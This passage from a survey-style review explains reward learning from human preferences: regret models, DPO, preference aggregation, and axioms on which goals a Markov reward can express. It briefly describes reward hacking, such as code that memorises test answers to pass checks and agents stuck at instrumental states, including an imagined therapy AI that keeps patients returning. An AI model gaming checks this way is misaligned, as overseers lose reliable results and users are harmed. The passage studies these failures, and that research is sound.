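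Inconsistent answers contain more information about how large a reward is. If people choose the safe clip over the winning clip 5% of the time, the formula implies a gap of about 3 points. A rate of 27% implies a gap of about 1 point. The inferred size of a reward comes from how often people appear to make mistakes, and it is only as accurate as the formula's account of those mistakes.

### What people compare

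The formula also assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it, a sum that Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. They call this shortfall regret. When chance plays no part,

regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the best return obtainable from a state.

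Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each step until it reaches its destination. Two clips start with the van five steps away. In one it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other two steps away.

| | Towards the destination | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −2 | −2 |
| Best return from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best return from the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

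The two clips have the same partial return, so that model predicts an even split. If the formula uses regret instead, it predicts that about 98% of choices will favour the clip in which the van approaches its destination. The two measures can also rank clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because only the scrape has been penalised so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

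To find out which measure people use, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. In the instructions, the van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount with each step. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured each model's prediction error with a logarithmic loss, on which guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which means the models typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret predicted better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

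The researchers then trained reward models on the same data. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually kept a small advantage. The researchers had collected some of the clip pairs specifically to help the partial return model. But the participants knew the rewards and could recognise most bad moves, which suited the regret model because it assumes that people recognise good behaviour. That assumption is less likely to hold when a beginner judges a chess game or a layperson judges a legal argument.

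*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people compare regret but the algorithm assumes they compare sums of reward. The algorithm then gives each step a score of minus its regret, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The corridor had rewards like this when the designer used the optimal values as potentials. Such rewards preserve the best policy, but a small error in them can change which policy is best. If the reward model scored a bump into the wall at +0.01 instead of −0.09, standing there forever would be worth 0.1, more than the 0 for walking to C.

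### Means treated as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a related mistake with worse consequences. In their example, Alice, who has an AI assistant, chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

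Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. For two clips with the same starting point, this implies the same choices as judging by regret, because the value of the start cancels. Suppose Alice compares single steps from the same starting point and the algorithm can assign rewards only to states. It has to attribute her choice to the reward of the state she reached, although she chose that state for what would come later. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons of this kind to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so it rewards the agent for reaching states from which it can expect high reward later.

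Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes it to the instrumental goal, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

If ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state for every step in each of the other two. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. If the reward model wrongly gives +5 for the instrumental goal instead of −1, completing the cycle appears to earn 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

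With these numbers, the agent gets stuck even if the learned reward is just over 2% value and the rest true reward. But if it could leave the common state on one attempt in ten, a cycle would take only 12 steps and appear to earn 8.75 per step, so the agent would keep completing it even with the +5 error. The agent is at risk of getting stuck when the real goal is hard to revisit and an intermediate state is easy to stay in. Unlike a potential-based bonus, the learned reward is given again on every step in that state, so the agent gains by never finishing.

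The theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of the error is probably too strict for real settings. But they point to a similar failure in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts of professional therapy. Persuading a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute is a normal early step. An AI rewarded for that step might repeat it forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

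### Direct preference optimisation

To train a chatbot by Christiano and colleagues' method, developers have people compare two replies to the same prompt. The reward model scores whole replies, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, which is the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty keeps the model near the kinds of replies that the reward model can judge. For a prompt x and a reply y, the training maximises the average of

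r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can reach the same optimum without training a separate reward model. At the optimum, the expression above must be equal for all replies to a prompt, since otherwise the policy could improve by moving some probability from a reply with a lower result to one with a higher result. This gives

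π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible reply, which is impractical. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels:

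P(y₁ preferred) = σ(β log[π\*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π\*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The right-hand side contains only policies. A developer can therefore adjust the language model itself until this formula fits people's choices.

Suppose the reference policy gives two replies a probability of 50% each, people prefer the first 73% of the time, and β is 1. The best-fitting policy gives the first reply 73% and the second 27%. The log-ratios are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. They differ by 1, which is the score gap a separate reward model would learn.

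In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation worked about as well as reinforcement learning or better. For summaries of online forum posts, the language model GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the summaries produced with direct preference optimisation to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the standard reinforcement learning method. Direct preference optimisation is also simpler, because the language model doesn't have to generate replies during training. However, if the comparisons come from a fixed collection, people never judge the replies that the model learns to give. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents learned the wrong behaviour from old comparisons of that kind.

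Whether any reward remains depends on what "reward" means. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as eliminating explicit reward modelling, whereas Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The system receives no score for what it has just done, so there is no reward signal in the usual sense. However, the update does use the log-ratio, and makes larger changes when the log-ratios rank the two replies wrongly. The objective remains, because the method has the same optimum as reward maximisation with a penalty. People's preferences remain most clearly, since the method removes the reward model but still uses a dataset of preferences, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out.

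However, the log-ratio is weak evidence that a language model has a goal, because one can calculate it for any two policies that give probabilities to the same replies. If a model is trained to imitate Shakespeare, its log-ratio relative to the model before that training is a reward function under which its present behaviour is optimal, given the penalty. The ratio describes how the model's behaviour changed, whatever caused the change.

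### Averaging over people

If 73% of comparisons favor one reply, everyone may slightly prefer it, or 73% of people may firmly prefer it while the other 27% firmly prefer the alternative. A reward model trained on pooled answers can't distinguish the two cases. The choice of β then determines how often the trained model gives the minority's preferred reply. In this example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 would raise the probability of the majority's reply from 73% to more than 99.99%.

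In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is answering. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning a comparison with another option.

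Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Annotators see every pair equally often.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to B. B does well because everybody prefers it to C, and without C in the comparisons A would have come first. The larger group could also make A win by lying. If its members said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators of real systems have the same kind of incentive.

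The Borda count also does not measure how strongly people feel. In the paper's example, a company training a chatbot to advise students on university admissions asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the 80% of users with high incomes, the information is a small nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth 10. Telling everyone has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of users prefer not to be told, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They add that giving less weight to strong feelings may sometimes be good, since a small group with extreme preferences could otherwise dominate.

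They also studied a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs of replies by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which standard applied to each pair. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, one trained only on the helpfulness data did so in 52%, and one trained on both did so in 25%.

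They propose predicting a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A harmful but useful reply gets a wide range because it scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. When they judged replies by the low end of the range, one version of the method scored the harmful reply higher in 13% of cases. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

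### Whether preferences are the right target

All of this work tries to estimate preferences better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, even if developers could estimate them perfectly.

One of their arguments is that a preference shows which option someone favors but not why. People form preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or health, and those reasons determine what they would want in a new situation. For example, an assistant that knows only that Alice chose vegetables can't tell whether to offer her healthier ice cream. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that economists have tried to exclude choices that come from addiction or bias, but that doing so requires ideas about what is good for people that the preferences don't contain.

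Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people can't always rank their options. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a rich country without political freedom may think neither is better, but not think they are equally good either. Giving each option a single reward number still ranks one above the other or makes them equal. People's preferences also change as they learn, so an assistant that aims to satisfy them needs a way to decide between a person's earlier and later wishes.

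They propose that developers train AI systems to meet standards suited to the systems' social roles and negotiated by the people affected. An assistant would then follow an agreed ideal of a good assistant, which might sometimes mean disappointing its user. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, goes further, arguing that even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It recommends, as a minimum standard, that AI systems be accurate rather than flattering.

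Stuart Russell, who worked with Ng on inferring rewards from behaviour, defends preferences as the target. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says he avoids the word "values" because it suggests that engineers should build a morality into the machine. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer and to treat those predictions as uncertain and incomplete. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of his book *Human Compatible*, he uses "preference" as economists do, for whatever a person would choose from a set of options.

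This defence answers part of the criticism. A preference between whole lives can take account of health, honesty and regret in a way that a quick choice between two replies can't. If Alice prefers a life in which she is healthy and eats ice cream, a machine given this preference will look for healthier ice cream. Role-based standards don't remove the need for preferences, since people who disagree about what makes a good assistant still have to choose between proposals. But Russell's version is much harder to measure. Developers can't show an annotator two whole lives and record a choice, so they would have to infer such preferences from behaviour, which is ambiguous. His version also leaves open what to do when a person has no settled preference between two lives.

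The disagreement matters less for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the use of rewards for tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people usually know how to weigh one consideration against another.

### Rewards from automatic checks

For mathematics and programming, developers now commonly use automatic checks as rewards. A program compares the model's final answer with a known answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained with rule-based checks and no learned reward model.

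When the reward is 1 for an output that passes a check, the developer can read the reward function instead of estimating it from human comparisons. The reward doesn't depend on which annotators the developer hired or on an assumption about how often they make mistakes. Whether an output that passes is also what somebody wanted depends on the check.

Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts lists and writes three tests for it. A function that sorts any list correctly gets a reward of 1, but so does one that only stores the three expected results. Anyone who read the code would prefer the first, but the reward doesn't reflect that preference. Similarly, a faulty mathematical argument that happens to reach the right number gets the full reward. A reward model trained on people's judgements might catch both problems, but it might also prefer a well-presented function that fails the tests.

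## Which preferences a reward function can express, 2019 to 2026

A developer who notices that a test rewards the wrong programs can write a better test. But some preferences rank behaviour in a way that no standard reward function can, however carefully it is written or however many human judgements it is based on. Researchers returned to the axioms of utility theory to find out which preferences these are.

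### Four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the axioms in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The axioms concern how a person ranks gambles. A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, A ~ B means they are equally good, and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

Completeness requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both, for any A and B. Someone offered jobs as a nurse and as a carpenter satisfies completeness if they prefer one or find them equally good, but not if they can't compare them.

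Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, must like tea at least as much as juice.

Independence requires that A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p between 0 and 1. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, one coin gives an apple on heads, another gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Under independence, someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin.

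Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some probability p. If someone prefers a picnic in the sun to a film, and a film to a picnic in the rain, then at some chance of sun they must be equally happy to risk the picnic or see the film.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of gambles satisfies all four axioms if and only if it matches the ranking by expected value of some utility function u. The values of u come from the break-even points. If the sunny picnic has utility 1, the wet picnic has utility 0, and the break-even chance of sun is 60%, then the film has utility 0.6. Setting the two picnics at 100 and 50 would put the film at 80 and lead to the same choices.

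### From a utility to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the outcome is a whole history of observations and actions. If someone's preferences between gambles on histories satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that this already yields a reward of sorts. After a history h, the next step t can earn the amount by which it raises the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

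Here h·t is the history h followed by the step t. If the empty history has a utility of 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. So the four axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis to hold, as long as the reward can depend on the whole history so far.

Such a reward has little practical use. A system with two actions has more than a million possible action sequences over 20 steps, and each might need its own reward value. For example, the reward for a cup of coffee could depend on how many cups came before. A Markov reward has one number for each kind of step, so it can represent a preference only if that preference has more structure than the four axioms require.

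A fixed discount factor limits which preferences a reward function can express. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows this with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down to the next path but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns a utility of 50 to staying on the high path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 100 to staying on the low path, along with utilities for several plans that involve jumping down. These preferences don't look irrational, but no reward function on the three paths fits them with a fixed discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, rewards that fit the high path and the jumping plans imply a utility of −20 for the middle path and −30 for the low one, which wrongly ranks the low path below the middle one.

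Pitis's axioms imply a discount that can vary with the state and action. It can exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the distant future still counts for less. He also proves that a reward with a fixed discount can always give the best policy its true utility, but it may give other policies the wrong utility, which matters if the learner never finds the best one.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) obtained a similar result by adding a single axiom, memorylessness. It requires that preferences between futures from a given state not depend on the path that led there. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to all later rewards. A stronger axiom, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1, which leaves a plain sum of rewards.

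### Alice's task and Bob's reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered the question from the designer's side. The designer, Alice, has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and can convey it only through a Markov reward. Which tasks she can convey depends on how "task" is defined.

If a task is a single policy that picks one action in each state, Alice can always convey it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that she can give a reward of 1 for every action the policy would choose and −1 for every other action. But Alice has to know the right action in every state before she can write this reward, so Bob has nothing left to work out. The reward also treats all mistakes alike, so at a junction, choosing the slower lane and driving through a red light both earn −1.

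A reward function can identify the best policy but rank the others incorrectly. This matters because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore define a task as a ranking of all policies, so a reward must also order the suboptimal ones correctly.

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies. Every acceptable policy must earn the same return, and every other policy must earn less. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may earn different returns as long as each beats all the others.
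- A partial ordering of policies. Alice might call some policies great, some good and some bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- A partial ordering of trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length. Alice might most like Bob to reach a goal safely within 30 steps, and failing that to reach a halfway point within 20.

They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their two main examples have only two states (left and right) and two actions.

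In the steady-state example, the one acceptable policy takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. Bob starts on the left, and action 2 keeps him there, so he never reaches the right state. A policy that takes action 2 in both states therefore leads to the same behaviour, and the two policies have the same return under every reward. The reward for a single policy described above makes Alice's choice optimal here, but the other policy is optimal too.

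In the other example, Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state. If Bob alternates between the states whatever he does, the return of a policy is one amount for its action in the left state (x₁ or x₂) plus another for its action in the right state (y₁ or y₂).

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | x₁ + y₂ | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | x₂ + y₁ | Yes |
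| 1 | 1 | x₁ + y₁ | No |
| 2 | 2 | x₂ + y₂ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards are. Similarly, traffic rules can have everyone drive on the left on every road, or on the right on every road, but the side shouldn't change from road to road.

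### Searching for a suitable reward

For any task in a finite environment, the algorithms of Abel and colleagues either find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. Their running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithms work because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Requiring one policy to have a higher return than another therefore gives a linear inequality, and linear programming can solve many of these together.

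For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to check only the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any worse policy can be improved one state at a time until it becomes optimal, and it passes through the fringe on the way. The method requires that rewards can take any value. If Alice may use only a fixed, finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

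A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but none that works in both. Suppose Alice wants Bob to take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other. In the first environment, action 1 keeps Bob where he is and action 2 moves him to the other state. In the second environment, the effects are swapped. If Bob does what Alice wants, he ends up in a different state in each environment. If rewards can depend only on the state, Alice has to give the higher reward to a different state in each environment, so she needs to know which environment Bob will be in.

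To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, for each of many small environments. The standard environment had four states and three actions, which allow 81 policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. Suitable rewards existed more often under the looser version of acceptability, and less often as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not confined to contrived examples, but the experiment doesn't show how often designers will meet them, because a random set of policies is not much like a task that a person would choose.

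A second experiment used a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. Alice accepted two very cautious policies. Under both, an agent next to the fire aims in a direction that can't lead into it and depends on slipping to make progress. With a reward from the algorithm, a Q-learning agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because such caution is not optimal under that reward.

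### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They first gave its phrases a precise meaning through four assumptions:

1. A goal is a preference relation over gambles on finite histories.
2. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it has produced so far are always at least as good a gamble.
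3. The cumulative sum is r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, where each step t has its own discount γ(t) between 0 and 1.
4. Reward maximisation describes a goal well if some r and γ rank all policies exactly as the goal does.

These definitions also cover tasks judged by their average reward. To the four axioms of utility theory they then add one more, temporal γ-indifference. For every step t and any gambles A and B on histories,

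[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

Here t·A is the gamble A preceded by the step t. Placing the same step before two gambles multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), but can't reverse the preference.

The axiom is easiest to picture when γ(t) = 1. A coin toss decides whether someone spends a week in Rome or at home, and one of the two weeks would begin with an hour's wait at a station. The axiom requires the person to be indifferent to which week has the wait. Someone who would mind waiting before Rome but not before a week at home violates it.

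The reward formula follows in a few lines. Let the empty history ε have a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the history that contains only the step t. Now take A to be some history h and B to be ε. The utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, so multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and therefore

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

A history is worth the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of the rest. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that any preference that can be expressed with such a reward and discount satisfies all five axioms. Under their assumptions, the reward hypothesis with a Markov reward therefore holds for exactly the goals that satisfy the axioms.

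The theorem fixes the reward up to multiplication by a positive number. Utilities can also be shifted by a constant, but rewards can't, which fits the earlier result that adding 1 to every reward kept the system out of C. Potential-based bonuses don't change the ranking of policies, but they do change how unfinished histories compare. The preferences in the theorem cover those histories too, so the bonuses don't contradict it.

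The preference also determines the discount. If a step is worth 1 and the same step twice in a row is worth 1.9, its discount is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts by comparing one-step and two-step histories and finding break-even gambles between them.

They have since published a version of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but no proof checker can determine whether people's goals satisfy those axioms.

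### Whose history counts

The theorem takes two forms, depending on who has the goal. With a subjective goal, the preferences concern the agent's own observations and actions, from which it can compute the reward. With an objective goal, the preferences belong to a designer, who has a separate stream of observations and sends the agent rewards that already include the discount.

The objective form can express more preferences, because the designer may see or remember more than the agent does. To reward the Hopper robot for a double backflip, a designer can count the turns and include the count in their own observations. The reward then depends only on the designer's latest observation, though the robot may be unable to predict the reward from its own observations.

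Bowling and colleagues use this framework to explain the two examples with Alice and Bob. The steady-state task conflicts with the second assumption. The two policies produce identical histories, so preferences over histories can't rank one above the other. Alice could reply that she cares what Bob would do on the right if something pushed him there, but she would then have to include that possibility in the environment.

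The task of choosing different actions satisfies the assumptions but violates the fifth axiom. Alice wants Bob to take action 2 on the right if he took action 1 on the left, and action 1 if he took action 2. The first step thus reverses her preference between the two continuations, while a discount can only weaken a preference or leave it unchanged.

### Several objectives and constraints

Designers often have several objectives, such as making a taxi both safe and punctual. They can give each objective its own reward and choose a rule for ranking policies by the resulting returns. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward can express such a ranking, a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. The result extends a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

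Many natural rules are not weighted sums. A designer might judge a taxi by the objective it does worst on, count how many targets it meets, or put safety first and use punctuality only to break ties. Apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward expresses any of these rules. Suppose each step can add one point to either the taxi's safety or its punctuality, and the designer wants to maximize the lower total. The right action depends on which total is lower, but a Markov reward doesn't depend on past totals.

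Another common rule is to maximise one return while keeping another above a threshold. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the next reward counts. In the left state, the system can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. The task is to maximise the average main reward while keeping the average second reward at 0 or above.

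Suppose the system starts on the left two thirds of the time.

| Policy on the left | Average main reward | Average second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1 | −1/3 |
| Always stay | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Move half the time | 2/3 | 0 |

The best permitted policy is to toss a coin. To reproduce it with one reward, a designer could try adding the second reward to the main one, weighted by λ. Moving would earn 1 − λ and staying would earn 0. Always moving is best if λ is below 1, and always staying is best if it is above 1. At 1, every policy ties, including the one that breaks the constraint, so no weight makes the coin toss the only best policy. Szepesvári describes a method that instead keeps adjusting the weight as the policy changes.

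Bowling and colleagues trace the difficulty to the axioms, using a small environment with two actions and four possible histories. The same reversal occurs with a taxi that must maximise its earnings while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above.

| Option | Earnings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful trip | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fast trip | 10 | −1 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss between careful trip and parking | 0.5 | 0.75 |
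| Coin toss between fast trip and parking | 5 | 0 |

The careful trip is better than the fast trip because the fast trip breaks the constraint. But if a coin toss decides between taking the trip and parking, both options satisfy the constraint and the fast one earns more, so the preference reverses. This violates independence, which requires the preference between the trips to stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of parking.

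### Risk

Many people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Utility theory can represent this preference. If utility is the square root of the amount, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

The difficulty arises when the amount is a return accumulated over many steps. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, and the discount is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of another's. Taking the square root of each reward before adding them gives a different result. Without discounting, two rewards of 5 would add up to 4.47, while the square root of their sum is 3.16.

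A cautious person's choice also depends on what they already have. If they have 100, the certain option has a utility of √105, or 10.247, and the gamble has an average utility of 10.268, the mean of √100 and √111. Someone who refused the gamble when they had nothing now accepts it. A Markov reward can't produce both choices unless the state includes the running total.

The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of steps, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. If an environment branches like a tree and the agent never returns to a state, each final state reveals the whole history, so a designer can attach any utility to that history. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this exception but consider it of little use, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward would not carry over to a different environment.

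### What an agent could have done

Some instructions concern what an agent is able to do. For example, a designer may want a robot to remain able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

A designer who knows the building can list the rooms that have no way back and use an ordinary reward that penalises entering them. If someone later reverses a one-way door, the list is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all of them unless the task doesn't depend on the environment. They count this as a failure because people use reinforcement learning largely to specify tasks for environments they don't know.

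Modal tasks can make robots safer. If a simulation understates how easily a robot slips, a robot that learned in it only to stay off a ledge may fall in the real world. Learning to avoid places from which it could quickly fall gives the robot a margin for error.

### Are the forbidden preferences rational?

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that a preference that violates the axioms is not a coherent goal. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often violate the axioms, but Bowling and colleagues distinguish people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them.

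This reply is persuasive in some cases. A designer who dislikes risk might score a policy by its average return minus three times the variance. A guaranteed return of 0 then scores 0, while a free coin toss for a prize of 1 scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, so the system would turn down the toss although it has nothing to lose. The rule that puts safety strictly before punctuality violates continuity, since no gain in punctuality can make up for any added risk. If every trip carries some risk, a taxi that follows this rule would stay in the garage, which few people who ask for safety first would want.

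Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of reason. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued, someone who cannot rank political freedom against wealth is not necessarily confused. Independence also has a well-known counterexample from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, and doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Independence implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either outcome. One can keep the axiom by redescribing the outcomes, so that a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat given by choice.

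### Adding to the state

A fuller state description can also repair violations of the fifth axiom. If the state includes Bob's previous action, Alice can give him a reward of 1 whenever he chooses a different action. If the state includes the running total, a cautious designer can set each step's reward to the increase in the square root of the total. Pitis's general method treats two histories as the same state only if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what comes next.

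The drawback is that the number of states can grow without limit, and the learner must either experience them all or have some way to generalise. The designer also has to know what is worth remembering. Developers of chatbots often avoid the problem by scoring a whole reply as one action. The score can then depend on anything in the reply, so the fifth axiom doesn't restrict preferences within it. The axiom applies again when the goal concerns a sequence of replies, each scored separately.

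For modal tasks, Skalse and Abate suggest that the agent learn a separate estimate of what it could achieve from each state, such as how reliably it could return to the start. The reward can then depend on that estimate, so the designer doesn't need a map of the environment. They outline this method but do not test it.

If preferences violate independence, adding memory to the state won't make them expressible as a reward function. An expected sum of rewards is still an average over histories, and averages always satisfy independence. A designer who wants to keep the average safety constraint, for example, has to define the goal as something other than maximising one expected sum.

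### Goals about the spread of returns

Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for particular constrained, multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks, and conclude that such tasks are often learnable even though no Markov reward expresses them. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues developed a more general approach for goals that depend on the whole distribution of returns.

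Ávila Pires and colleagues add a record of past rewards, which they call the stock, to the state. The learner then estimates how likely each possible return is, whereas ordinary methods estimate only the average. The method can be used to maximise the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst 5%, as a cautious pension fund might, or to keep a quantity near a set level, as the body does with its temperature. It does not cover every possible preference, and they also study which goals it can't optimise.

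The system still receives one number at each step, but the designer must also choose how to judge the distribution of returns, so the rewards alone no longer determine the goal. For example, a system choosing between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing takes the gamble if it maximises the average return, but takes the 5 if it maximises the average of the worse half of its outcomes.

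## Is reward what a trained system aims at? The argument of 2021 to 2025

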